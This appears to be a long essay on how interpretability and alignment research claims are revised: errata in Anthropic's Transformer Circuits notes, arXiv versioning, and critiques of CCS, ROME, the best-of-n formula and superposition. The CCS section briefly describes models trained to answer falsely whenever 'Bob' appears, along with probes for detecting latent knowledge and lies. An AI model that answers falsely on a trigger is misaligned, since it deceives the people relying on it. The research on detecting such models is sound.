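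This is a reasonable defence of the experiments, but anyone who had read only the title would have thought the paper made the claim that the authors now disowned. As in the skip-trigram dispute, the authors said that a critic was answering a stronger claim than they had intended. Nakkiran also argued in a note that the paper's formal definition of a non-robust feature was vacuous, because under that definition every dataset has such features. The reply to Nakkiran doesn't address this, though Engstrom and colleagues agreed in response to a different comment that a more precise theory was an important task for future research.

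Distill gave each comment its own page, author line and suggested citation, so critics received a citable publication, which a forum comment doesn't provide. Readers also saw the authors' answer on the same page as the comment. But someone had to recruit the commenters and collect the replies, and Distill could do this only for papers it thought worth the effort. Goh credits Shan Carter, a Distill editor, with starting the project. People who found the paper on arXiv still depended on its authors to revise it.

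In July 2021, Distill's volunteer editors announced a hiatus, and the journal's last two articles came out that September. The editors were burnt out and had come to think that authors could publish most articles of this kind themselves.

### From Distill to the Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic launched its Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2021, naming it after Distill's Circuits thread, a series of articles about how an image-recognition network works. Chris Olah, a founder of Distill, led the new Thread's first major paper, and Shan Carter, another Distill founder, had joined the team by January 2024. The paper has a "Comments & Replications" section, where other researchers can contribute comments and the team can add updates. The section credits Distill's discussion article as an inspiration.

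The main difference is that no independent editor decides which criticisms appear. In January 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that comments added long after publication "might not be seen" and began listing recent comments in its monthly notes.

Some outside comments lead to further work. In 2023, Anthropic's team reported that most entries in its widest sparse autoencoders rarely activated. Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic by then, repeated the work and noticed that the parts of these entries that read the model's activations pointed in nearly the same direction, even when he trained the autoencoder from a different random start. He couldn't explain it. In February 2024, Anthropic suggested that these entries had never become useful, and that training had removed their weights on most neurons, leaving only those on neurons that are always weakly active, where the weights further suppressed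 the entries. The team concluded that the shared direction was a side effect of the familiar problem of useless entries.

### The composition diagram

The Thread's best-documented correction concerns a different part of the paper involved in the skip-trigram dispute, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied a model with two layers of attention heads, in which a second-layer head can use information written by a first-layer head. They call this composition. Composition lets the model form induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. A first-layer head marks each word with the word before it, and the induction head then looks for earlier uses of the current word and copies what followed.

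To find out which heads work together, the authors multiplied the heads' weight matrices (grids of numbers) and measured the size of the product. One kind of composition affects what a second-layer head looks for in earlier words, and its product has the form

*M* = *W*<sub>Q</sub>ᵀ *W*<sub>K</sub> *W*<sub>O</sub> *W*<sub>V</sub>

The first two matrices belong to the second-layer head and the last two to the first-layer head. The authors measured size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They divided this by the norms of the two heads' own matrices so that heads with large weights wouldn't automatically score highly.

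*M* is a large matrix, but moving the first matrix in the product to the end gives a much smaller one that is quicker to compute. This shortcut is valid for the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), because Tr(*AB*) = Tr(*BA*), and for the non-zero eigenvalues, which also stay the same. The team had written a software library that used such shortcuts, but it wrongly applied one to the Frobenius norm.

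A two-by-two example is enough to show the problem. Writing each matrix as a list of its rows, let

*A* = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and *B* = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

Then *AB* = [[0, 0], [0, 0]], which has norm 0, while *BA* = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], which has norm 1. Both products have trace 0, so checking the trace wouldn't have revealed the mistake. The square of the norm of *AB* equals Tr(*A*ᵀ*A* *BB*ᵀ), which is a valid shortcut, but it rearranges a different product.

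The library's wrong number happened to measure how much the second-layer head builds its search from the same information that the first-layer head has moved. An induction head should do this with the head that marks the previous word, so the faulty calculation picked out that connection very strongly and filtered out most of the others. This gave an unusually clean diagram of a model with one important connection.

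Elhage and colleagues say that the bug affected only this diagram. The corrected version still shows the link between the induction heads and the previous-word head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several words. The team concluded that there was more composition in the model than it had seemed. This changed the claim that the model used hardly any composition beyond the simplest possible mechanism. It did not change the main claim about induction heads, which had other support, such as a test in which these heads correctly continued repeated sequences of random tokens.

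Anthropic put a notice headed "Correction" directly above the faulty diagram, and put the explanation and the new diagram near the end of the article. The old diagram's caption still reads "there is only significant K-composition, and only with one layer 0 head" (layer 0 is the first layer). Readers have to go to the end of a very long article to learn that this is out of date.

The undated correction appears beside a summary of follow-up research "as of February 2023", so the two may have been published together, about 14 months after the paper. The first public qualification came earlier and, as with the gated autoencoder paper, on a forum. In a comment there, the author who had written the library said that the bug had led the team to misunderstand the induction heads in this model, and that the correction was on a list of changes he planned to make to past papers.

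The mistake was in the code. The formula printed in the paper was right, so anyone who programmed the measure from it would have avoided the bug. The measure is still in use, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces* (2026) discusses it as an existing way to compare heads in different layers.

### Ghost grads, January to April 2024

The team can change its mind much faster in its monthly notes. Ghost grads was a trick for training sparse autoencoders, in which many dictionary entries "die", or stop responding to anything. Dead entries still use computing time, and they could make up more than half the dictionary in very large autoencoders. The team had previously restarted them during training, a method called "resampling".

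In January 2024, Anthropic said it had found a significantly better method. At each training step, the program rebuilt the activations as usual and calculated what was missing. It then ran the dead entries by themselves, using a function that always gives a positive output, and scaled their combined output to half the size of the missing part. It added a penalty for the difference between this scaled output and the missing part, which pushed each dead entry towards rebuilding something the live ones had left out. The team reported very few dead entries, often none, and results at least as good as with resampling for the same number of live entries. The method roughly doubled the computing needed, but the team thought this was often worth it.

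In February, Anthropic reported a bug that had marked every entry as dead at the start of training, so all of them had received the extra push. Fixing it, however, made the results slightly worse. The team also wanted to be clearer about how confident it was in ghost grads. The method had helped a lot on one-layer models, but early experiments showed little difference on larger ones, and the team didn't understand well when or why it helped.

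In March, Anthropic wrote that several of its earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference, because other changes, including bug fixes, had improved the training process. By April, its new training recipe used neither ghost grads nor resampling. The team had seen no benefit from either, and fewer than 1% of the entries were dead at the end of training. The team thought the most important change was to the penalty that keeps most entries at zero, which now also accounted for how much each entry contributes to the rebuilt activations.

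The first qualification came after about a month and the change of view after about two. The January claim may never have been wrong, since the team maintained that its earlier methods had been improvements at the time. But a researcher choosing a training method in April needed to know that the advice no longer applied.

Anthropic later added a note under the January heading that the team's views on ghost grads have changed, with a link to the March update. The February page has the same note, and another about two more training choices that the team had reconsidered. The notes don't state the new views, and the January one skips the February bug report. Even so, someone who finds the original advice through a search engine can easily see that it is out of date.

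### Links that are missing

The same February page also described a penalty based on the tanh function. Autoencoders trained with it scored better on the usual measures, often by a wide margin, but their entries were much harder to interpret. The team tried hard to fix this but failed, and wrote that the approach "no longer seems promising". Eleven months later, in January 2025, Anthropic published a recipe that uses a tanh penalty.

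The February result may still be right, because the new recipe also changes other parts of the autoencoder. But the February page doesn't warn readers that the team went back to tanh, although the notes on ghost grads and the two other training choices just above the tanh note both have warnings. A reader could reasonably assume that the tanh result still stands. Perhaps authors remember to add links when they abandon something they recommended, but forget when they return to something they had given up on.

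The January 2025 page also has an ordinary erratum. The team had written that the initial weights should be random numbers between −1/*n* and 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of activations going into the autoencoder. The correct limits are −1/√*n* and 1/√*n*. If *n* is 4,096, the wrong formula makes the initial weights 64 times too small. The notice at the top gives both versions, so people who used the old formula can see what to change. The notice is undated, so the page doesn't show how long the error stood.

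Other articles change how one should read earlier work without correcting a specific claim. A 2026 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread introduces HeadVis, a tool for working out what an attention head does, and tries it on heads from Claude Haiku 3.5. It cites earlier findings that a head can behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on one specific dataset, which is a good reason to be careful with general descriptions of heads based on narrow tests. Someone compiling a critique timeline probably wouldn't count the article as a qualification, though, because it doesn't identify any claim as too strong.

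### Remarks at a lab meeting

The request to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting goes back at least to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). A 2025 progress report on the Transformer Circuits Thread includes the same request and begins with an ambitious approach to understanding attention, followed by smaller studies. Much of this would never have appeared without an informal outlet. Anthropic says its updates include minor points that it is unlikely ever to write a paper about.

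Readers who follow the request start with less confidence in a claim, so less goes wrong if it fails. The team seems comfortable with that risk. In the April 2024 update, Tom Henighan of Anthropic compared interpretability to the study of heat when scientists still believed in caloric, a supposed invisible fluid that made things hot. Caloric didn't exist, but Sadi Carnot used the idea to work out principles that engineers still use. Henighan expected the field's first theories to be wrong as well, but thought they could still be useful.

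But readers may not treat the notes so lightly. At least one open-source library for training sparse autoencoders added ghost grads, and another research team tried the method and found that it did worse than resampling. Researchers should follow up interesting suggestions in this way, but doing so took more time than a passing remark usually would. Anthropic's notes are also unusually influential. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, and 17 of them were on its own team.

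The comparison with a lab meeting also becomes less accurate over time. People who hear a suggestion at one meeting will probably attend the next, where they can hear that it didn't work. Someone who follows a link straight to the section on ghost grads may see neither the request at the top of the page nor the following month's update. The link to the March update helps this reader much more than a general request for caution does.

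Anthropic sometimes presents its notes as more than passing remarks. The January 2025 recipe was meant to be "a useful starting point for external groups", and it gives exact settings to copy. Anyone who had copied the formula with the missing square root needed to know about the error, however tentatively the team had introduced the page.

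## Revised versions on arXiv

Anthropic can add a note to an old web page without changing the rest, but authors who want to change anything in an announced arXiv paper must submit a replacement, which becomes a new version. This applies even to the comments field, a line of free text on the paper's page. According to arXiv's help page *To replace an article*, authors could otherwise backdate their changes, since the paper's page would still show the date of the last version. The only things authors can add without creating a new version are a journal reference, a DOI (a published article's permanent identifier) and a report number.

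Ginsparg recalls that authors could at first update a paper without any record of the change. They could add new material under an old date, or remove a passage that other papers had cited. arXiv therefore began keeping every version with its own date, which makes it fairly easy to establish who claimed what and when.

The second version of an arXiv paper has "v2" after its identifier, the third "v3", and so on. A link without a version number leads to the latest version, so new readers get the corrected text by default. In this respect arXiv works better than a forum, where the correction may be in a comment far below the mistake.

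arXiv asks authors to explain each replacement in the comments field, and warns that readers will otherwise "generally assume the worst". One of its sample explanations is "Revised argument in section 3, results unchanged." Authors can also lose an explanation by accident, because each version's comment replaces the last. If they describe a correction in version 2 and write only "typos corrected" for version 3, the latest page no longer mentions the correction.

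### Why readers miss the new version

arXiv doesn't alert people who have already downloaded a paper. Its daily emails to subscribers list replacements, but only up to version 5. That limit probably does little harm. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, studied computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017 and found that only about 1% had more than five versions. The greater difficulty is that a reader of version 1 has to subscribe, spot a familiar title in the list of replacements, and then work out what changed.

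Citations rarely show which version of a preprint the citing author read. arXiv accepts citations with a version number, but the usual form leaves it out. After a revision, a careful author can therefore appear to have misreported the paper. In the invented probe example, someone who cited the preprint in May 2025 as showing that the probe caught 96% of lies was reporting it correctly, but from November the same link leads to a version that gives 78%.

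*AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that AI writing tools may quote a claim from one version of a paper while citing another. It recommends taking the title, date and any quoted claims from the same version.

Websites that copy titles and abstracts from arXiv may be slow to update them. In a 2026 forum post, *How to update paper metadata with the latest version*, an author complained that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and papers, still showed the title and abstract from version 1 about two weeks after both had changed in version 5.

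### How often authors revise

*Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (Klein, Farb and colleagues, 2018) found that about 35% of arXiv's 1.2 million papers had more than one version. The share seems to have risen a little since then. *Hidden Secrets in the arXiv* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.1 million, or about 41%, of the 2.7 million papers posted with source files by the end of 2025 had more than one version.

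Lin and colleagues compared preprints that were later published with those that weren't:

| Number of versions | Later published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 22.9% | 17.7% |
| 3 to 5 | 15.5% | 8.3% |
| More than 5 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The true share of published preprints with a single version is probably higher than 60.5%. The team left out papers whose authors posted no update after publication, because it wanted to compare final texts. It also left out papers published under a new title, and many of those authors had never updated their preprints.

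Recent AI papers may get revised sooner. Of 1,985 language-technology papers from 2026 covered in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), 41% already had at least two versions by October. Tang and colleagues found that updates took an average of 41 days in 2019, but they collected their data in February 2020, so they may have missed slower revisions of papers from late 2019.

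If about 60% of papers never get a second version, authors correct at most about 40% of papers on arXiv. Any mistakes in the single-version papers are still there.

### What changes between versions

A new version may not correct anything. Authors often upload the camera-ready text, the final copy prepared for a conference, and many of its changes answer reviewers' requests. For *Re3* (2024), researchers labelled 11,648 sentence-level edits in 314 pairs of document versions by type and purpose. For 42 of the documents, they also identified 560 review sentences that might have prompted changes, and found 413 links between those sentences and revisions.

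Tan and Lee (2014), in *A Corpus of Sentence-level Revisions in Academic Writing*, asked whether revision makes claims stronger or weaker. They matched sentences in the first and last versions of about 23,000 arXiv papers from 2011. Most changes were rewrites, and far fewer were typo fixes. They took 500 sentence pairs from abstracts and introductions and had nine online workers judge whether the later sentence in each pair was stronger.

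At least five of the nine gave the same answer for 386 pairs. The later sentence was stronger in 194 of these, about as strong in 99 and weaker in 93, so authors strengthened these statements about twice as often as they weakened them.

The real ratio may be less lopsided. The workers agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.24 across all 500 pairs), and they tended to mistake extra detail for strength. One sentence claimed support from "numerics and experiments" until its authors narrowed this to simulations of a special case and a single experimental data set. Most workers called the new sentence stronger because it was more specific. They made a similar choice about a mathematical paper whose authors had added a condition to a theorem, which made the theorem cover fewer cases.

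Tan and Lee's method would also miss some important corrections. They classed a change as a typo if it altered fewer than three characters, which would include changing 96% to 78%. They ignored formulas, so the corrected definition in the gated autoencoder paper wouldn't have appeared in their data.

Measures of overall similarity are even less sensitive. Klein and colleagues compared the latest arXiv versions of about 12,000 papers, most of them in physics, with the journal articles, and found that the text had generally changed very little. One of their measures was

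similarity = (combined length − edit distance) / combined length

where the edit distance is the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If two versions of a 30,000-character paper differ only in that 96% has become 78%, their similarity is above 0.9999.

*CASIMIR* (2024), a collection of revised scientific articles, separates edits to content from edits to grammar and format. That helps, but an edit to content could be an added example or the removal of the main result. Tracking particular words might be more useful. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* tracked the phrase "rather than" in the first and latest versions of 793 papers and found that revision didn't remove it. Tracking "significantly" or "state of the art" in the same way would come closer to showing how often authors tone down their claims.

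### How the activation addition paper changed

In August 2023, Alexander Turner, Lisa Thiergart and colleagues posted a paper on steering a language model by changing its activations while it runs. To make a model more loving, they run it on the word "Love" and again on "Hate", and subtract the second set of activations from the first. They then add the difference to the activations for a user's prompt:

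new activations = **h** + *c*(**h**₊ − **h**₋)

Here **h** is the prompt's activations at a chosen layer, **h**₊ and **h**₋ are the activations of the two words, and *c* sets the strength. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model produced an insult and the steered model produced a declaration of love.

By the fifth version, dated 10 October 2024, the paper had a new title and a different main claim.

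| | Early version | Fifth version, about 14 months after the first |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization* | *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* |
| Main claim in the abstract | "takes far less compute/implementation than finetuning" | "we achieve SOTA on negative-to-positive sentiment shift and detoxification" |
| Models named in the abstract | GPT-2, Llama-13B, GPT-J-6B | LLaMA-3 and OPT, among others |

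(Finetuning is further training on chosen examples, and SOTA means "state of the art", or better than all earlier methods.)

In the early version of *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues mostly tested whether they could make GPT-2 talk about weddings without damaging its general knowledge. In the revision, they kept these experiments, added comparisons with rival methods, and removed the claim about finetuning from the abstract. They explain in a footnote to the new experiments that they didn't compare the method with finetuning because they wanted to consider lighter interventions. The old claim is probably still true, since the method needs no training, but anyone who cites the paper for it will no longer find it in the abstract.

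The new claim is bolder and depends partly on which methods are compared. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) report a toxicity score of 0.112 for the steered OPT model, 8% below the 0.122 of the next-best method they list. They left out a method with a reported score of 0.043 because they couldn't reproduce the result and considered its text too disfluent for practical use. But that method scored 54.6 for disfluency (lower is better), compared with 56.6 for the next-best method in their table.

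This revision was mainly an expansion, whereas Redwood toned its abstract down. Neither new abstract mentions the one it replaced.

Some later sources mix up the two versions of the steering paper. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) cites the paper under its old title, 16 months after the fifth version. This doesn't prove that anyone read the old text, because researchers often reuse old bibliography entries. *Angular Steering* (2025) gives the new title and the date October 2024, which together identify the version almost as well as a version number would. The paper's record in the Astrophysics Data System, a bibliographic database, combines the new abstract with the date August 2023, although the abstract reports results on LLaMA-3, which Meta didn't release until 2024.

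Copies of the early text also remain online. In April 2025, ar5iv, a site that turns arXiv papers into web pages, still had an early version at the paper's address without a version number. In August 2026, co-author Gavin Leech's page about the paper still had an early abstract that included the comparison with finetuning.

### How to check a paper's history

Checking a paper's main claim usually takes a few minutes.

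1. Open the paper's arXiv page without a version number and find the submission history, which gives the date of every version. If there is only one, the authors have corrected nothing on arXiv, though they may have done so on a forum or their own website.
2. Add "v1" to the identifier to open the first version's page, then do the same for the later ones. Read the comments field on each, because the latest page may have lost an earlier explanation. A version with a reason but no text to download is a withdrawal.
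3. Compare the first and latest titles and abstracts. For the steering paper, this is enough to show that the main claim changed.
4. Search both texts for the exact number or sentence that matters. If it has changed, open the versions in between to find out when. For a long paper, it may be easier to download the source files of both versions and run them through a program that lists the differences. About 93% of arXiv papers have source files, and those of old versions stay available. They can also contain things the authors never meant to publish, and Pennekamp and colleagues found reviewers' comments and discussions between co-authors in some of them.
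5. Look for a conference or journal version, searching by author as well as title. Lin and colleagues matched about 11% of their preprints to publications with a different title. The published claims may differ from those in the latest arXiv version, as they do for *Strong Model Collapse*.
6. When citing the paper, include the version number. If a later version drops the claim, readers can then still find the text that the citation relied on.

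## Follow-up papers and outside reviews that weaken an earlier claim

Only a paper's authors can post a new version of it on arXiv, so critics who want other researchers to find and cite their objection usually have to write their own paper, which can take a year. By then, someone has often made much the same point on a forum with less evidence.

### Finding what a model believes

A language model can give a false answer even when its activations contain information about the right one. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (7 December 2022), Collin Burns and three colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find that information without using answers labelled as right or wrong. The method interested safety researchers because people may one day ask AI systems questions whose answers no human can check.

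CCS takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the model's activations for both versions. From each it subtracts the average for all the "Yes" versions or all the "No" versions, so that a probe can't simply detect which word is there. The probe then gives a probability *p*⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and *p*⁻ that the "No" version is true. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

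[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term stops the probe from answering 50% to everything. Burns and colleagues argued that few features besides truth would be consistent in this way. On average across six models and ten datasets, CCS was about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

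Robert Huben seems to have been the first to object publicly, in a forum post in late December, about three weeks after the paper. On 13 March 2023, Fabien Roger reported on LessWrong that random probes reached 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. For most datasets, he also found more than 20 probes that used completely different information from one another and did about as well as the CCS probe. This made it hard to say that CCS had found the model's one "truth" direction.

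At the end of May, Scott Emmons pointed out in a forum post that principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reached 97% of CCS's accuracy when applied to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations. The pairs therefore accounted for nearly all of CCS's accuracy, and the consistency formula added very little. Emmons took the figures from the original paper, so any careful reader could have made the same point on the day it came out. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) later cited the post.

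The first full paper to criticise CCS was probably *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, which Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann posted on 30 June 2023. They found that CCS and a similar method failed to generalise in very basic ways. On 15 December 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, which included a proof and new experiments.

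They proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the CCS formula perfectly. For example, a probe could give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 if the question mentions a bridge, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms of the formula would then always be zero, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on the correct answer.

This only shows that such a probe could exist, so the team also tested what CCS finds in practice. They asked models whether movie reviews were positive, and added either "banana" or "shed" at random to each one. CCS tended to learn which word had been added. In another test, the text also gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS tended to predict her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

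Burns had partly anticipated this in a forum post eight days after the paper, where he accepted that other features, such as what a typical person would believe, might be just as consistent as the truth. He expected a model to contain only a few of them, so researchers could find them all and work out which was which. Farquhar and colleagues, however, expected future methods of this kind to have the same trouble telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

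The contrast pairs held up better than the formula. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* studies models trained to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. A probe trained on contrast pairs labeled with the right answers recovered 89% of the performance gap between truthful and untruthful prompts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the unsupervised version. It describes CCS as implicitly assuming that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after the subtraction, and proposes a different way to remove distracting features.

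The lag was about 3 weeks to the first forum post and 373 days to Farquhar and colleagues' paper. A researcher who followed the forum could have begun to doubt CCS almost a year earlier than one who waited for that paper. But the early posts didn't establish whether CCS merely worked less well than people thought or searched for the wrong thing. Only the proof and the banana experiment made a strong case that it searched for the wrong thing. The paper cites several of the forum posts.

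### Locating and editing facts

On 10 February 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues posted "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT". They wanted to know where a model stores facts such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle".

Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing. They gave the model the start of a sentence about the Space Needle and added noise to its activations for those words until it no longer predicted "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations one place at a time and measured how much the prediction of "Seattle" recovered. Restoring the middle-layer blocks of neurons at the last word of the subject's name had an especially strong effect. They concluded that these blocks play a large part in recalling facts.

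They then changed the model at such a place. In each block, a matrix *W* turns an input *k*, which here stands for the subject, into an output that helps to produce the answer. If *v* is the output that would give a new answer, the edited matrix is

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying both sides by *k* gives *Ŵk* = *v*, so the model produces the new answer for that subject. The matrix *C* summarises the block's usual inputs, and including it keeps the change to other facts small. The edits worked well, which looked like good evidence that tracing had found the right place.

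The first criticism was of the "editing" half of the claim. On 30 December 2022, 323 days after the paper, Jacques Thibodeau argued in a LessWrong post called "But is it really in Rome?" that an edit mostly attaches a new answer to the subject's name and doesn't change the model's wider knowledge of the subject. Meng and colleagues had already said that their edits work in only one direction.

Eleven days later, on 10 January 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues challenged the other half in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* Many researchers had tested claims about where a model stores something by editing that place and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. Hase and colleagues wrote that this method gives "an incomplete picture that has led to misleading interpretations". A successful edit doesn't show that the place was necessary or that it was the best place to edit.

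"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced several hundred facts in the model GPT-J and then tried editing each fact in different layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits to a fact traced to layer 6 should work best around layer 6, and edits to one traced to layer 20 should work best around layer 20. The strength of the tracing result was almost no help in predicting which layer was best for a particular fact. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but the good layers were much the same whatever tracing had found. The paper also tested other kinds of edit, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. Even in the most favourable case, adding the tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation in success than the choice of layer did alone.

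Meng and colleagues don't seem to have published a formal reply, but their paper contains a partial defence. They had tried edits at every layer of GPT-2 XL and found that the middle layers worked best, which are roughly the layers tracing identified on average. The two results are compatible, since tracing might identify a good region for facts in general without helping with any single fact.

Hase and colleagues undermined the inference from "this edit worked here" to "the model stores this fact here", but left the editing method and the tracing measurements intact. The problem was an overstated interpretation rather than a bug, which may be why 334 days passed before a paper tested it, even though the test required no new tools.

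### The best-of-*n* formula

On 2 September 2020, OpenAI researchers posted "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback", which gave the divergence of best-of-*n* sampling as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The formula is right if the model never writes the same answer twice, but it is wrong in general, and the error stood for more than three years.

To see why, rank all the possible answers from worst (0) to best (1). The rank of a single random answer is equally likely to be anywhere in between. The best of *n* has rank *u* with density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, because the other *n* − 1 answers all have to be worse. The divergence between the two is

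∫₀¹ *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ log(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) d*u* = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

If one answer has a probability of one half, it takes up half of the ranking. Choosing between two copies of it changes nothing, but the formula still counts that choice. Treating several ranks as one answer can only reduce the divergence, so the formula gives an upper bound.

The smallest example has two equally likely answers and *n* = 2. The better answer loses only if both samples are the worse one, which happens a quarter of the time. The true divergence is therefore

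¾ log(¾ ÷ ½) + ¼ log(¼ ÷ ½) = 0.131

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The formula gives log 2 − ½ = 0.193, which is 48% too high.

Ahmad Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is a bound in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), which they posted on 3 January 2024, 1,218 days after the original. They also proposed a better estimate, which uses the probability ε of the chosen answer and treats the top ε of the ranking as a single answer:

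∫₀¹⁻ᵉ *nv*ⁿ⁻¹ log(*nv*ⁿ⁻¹) d*v* + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) log[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε]

The upper limit of the integral is 1 − ε. In the two-answer example, ε is ½ and the estimate is 0.179. This is closer to 0.131 but still too high, because the estimate lumps together only the better answer's half of the ranking.

OpenAI's researchers don't appear to have replied. They could argue that they were studying summaries, and a model rarely writes the same summary twice. With 1,000 equally likely answers and *n* = 16, the formula is too high by only about 0.00001 nats. The error matters when answers are short, when the model strongly prefers one answer, or when *n* is very large.

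At least one later study did use a very large *n*. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues studied what happens when people optimize too hard against a reward model, taking the best of up to 60,000 answers. For 60,000 answers, the formula gives about 10 nats. If the best possible answer to some question had a probability of one in a thousand, the true figure for that question would be close to log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

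Schaeffer and colleagues list this study among four that used the formula, and they knew of nobody who had rechecked any of them. Gao and colleagues' main finding, that true quality first rises and then falls as optimization increases, would probably still hold. For a given question, the true divergence always rises with *n*, so correcting the divergence values would move the peak along the axis but wouldn't remove it. The fitted curves could change more. So could comparisons with reinforcement learning at the same divergence, because the formula overstates how far best-of-*n* moves from the original model. Somebody with the original samples could probably check this fairly quickly.

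### Whether neurons mix unrelated ideas

In March 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published "Zoom In" in Distill. They described a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They called this superposition. Their idea was that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated things with the same ones. If networks do this everywhere, researchers have to separate these features before studying them, and that became the main reason for using sparse autoencoders.

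Cammarata rejected this reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He and Olah had believed that the network stored the car among the dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out, but he now says that no later neuron does this. He also knows of no other published circuit of that kind. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

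Cammarata blames the messy last layer of the old image model on the model's design. He and his colleagues had once found almost no easily interpretable neurons in that layer, but when he retrained the model with ordinary improvements, 99–100% of the layer's neurons were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs as two separate "neuron poles", and he estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main function and another 7% have two related functions. In 2023, Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" had given the median neuron in a small one-layer model an interpretability score of 0 out of 14.

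Those figures come from different models and measures, so they don't show how much of the change is due to better tools. Cammarata also admits that the 90% depends on how many of a neuron's weak responses one includes and on what counts as one thing, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports some sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

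More evidence came on 10 November from Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. A judge model given a short written description of a neuron could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, though this was a fairly easy test because the comparison was with random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated things.

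*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study Anthropic published on 23 November, examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

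This weakens the conclusion that researchers can't work with neurons directly, but not the old observation that one neuron can fire on very different inputs. It is less clear how useful neurons are in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than a keyword search.

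The older view still has defenders. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) wrote in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* on 21 August that each neuron contributes to several features, so Anthropic published both views within about three months. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons explained an older image model, AlexNet, less well than principal components did. Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in the running total that a model's layers read from and add to, but not in the neurons.

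Eighteen days after Goodfire's paper appeared, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that all the paper's figures on weak activations came from one model. The post reports a test of 23 models that measured how many neurons each needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per word or piece of a word. Goodfire had also left out some neurons that are always active. Counting them raises the share kept in its model from 7.8% to about 18%. In the post, inneratom-ai asked Goodfire for a response, but the page shows one point and no comments.

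How long the correction took depends on which claim you follow. Cammarata changed his reading of the car circuit about six and a half years after publishing it. Others had addressed the wider question before him. A forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, described three ways a neuron could respond to unrelated things without superposition. In November 2025, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab, showed that circuits built from neurons can be small and still faithful to the model. On 30 January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Cammarata's essay attracted far more attention than either, so many people will probably remember October 2026 as the date of the correction.

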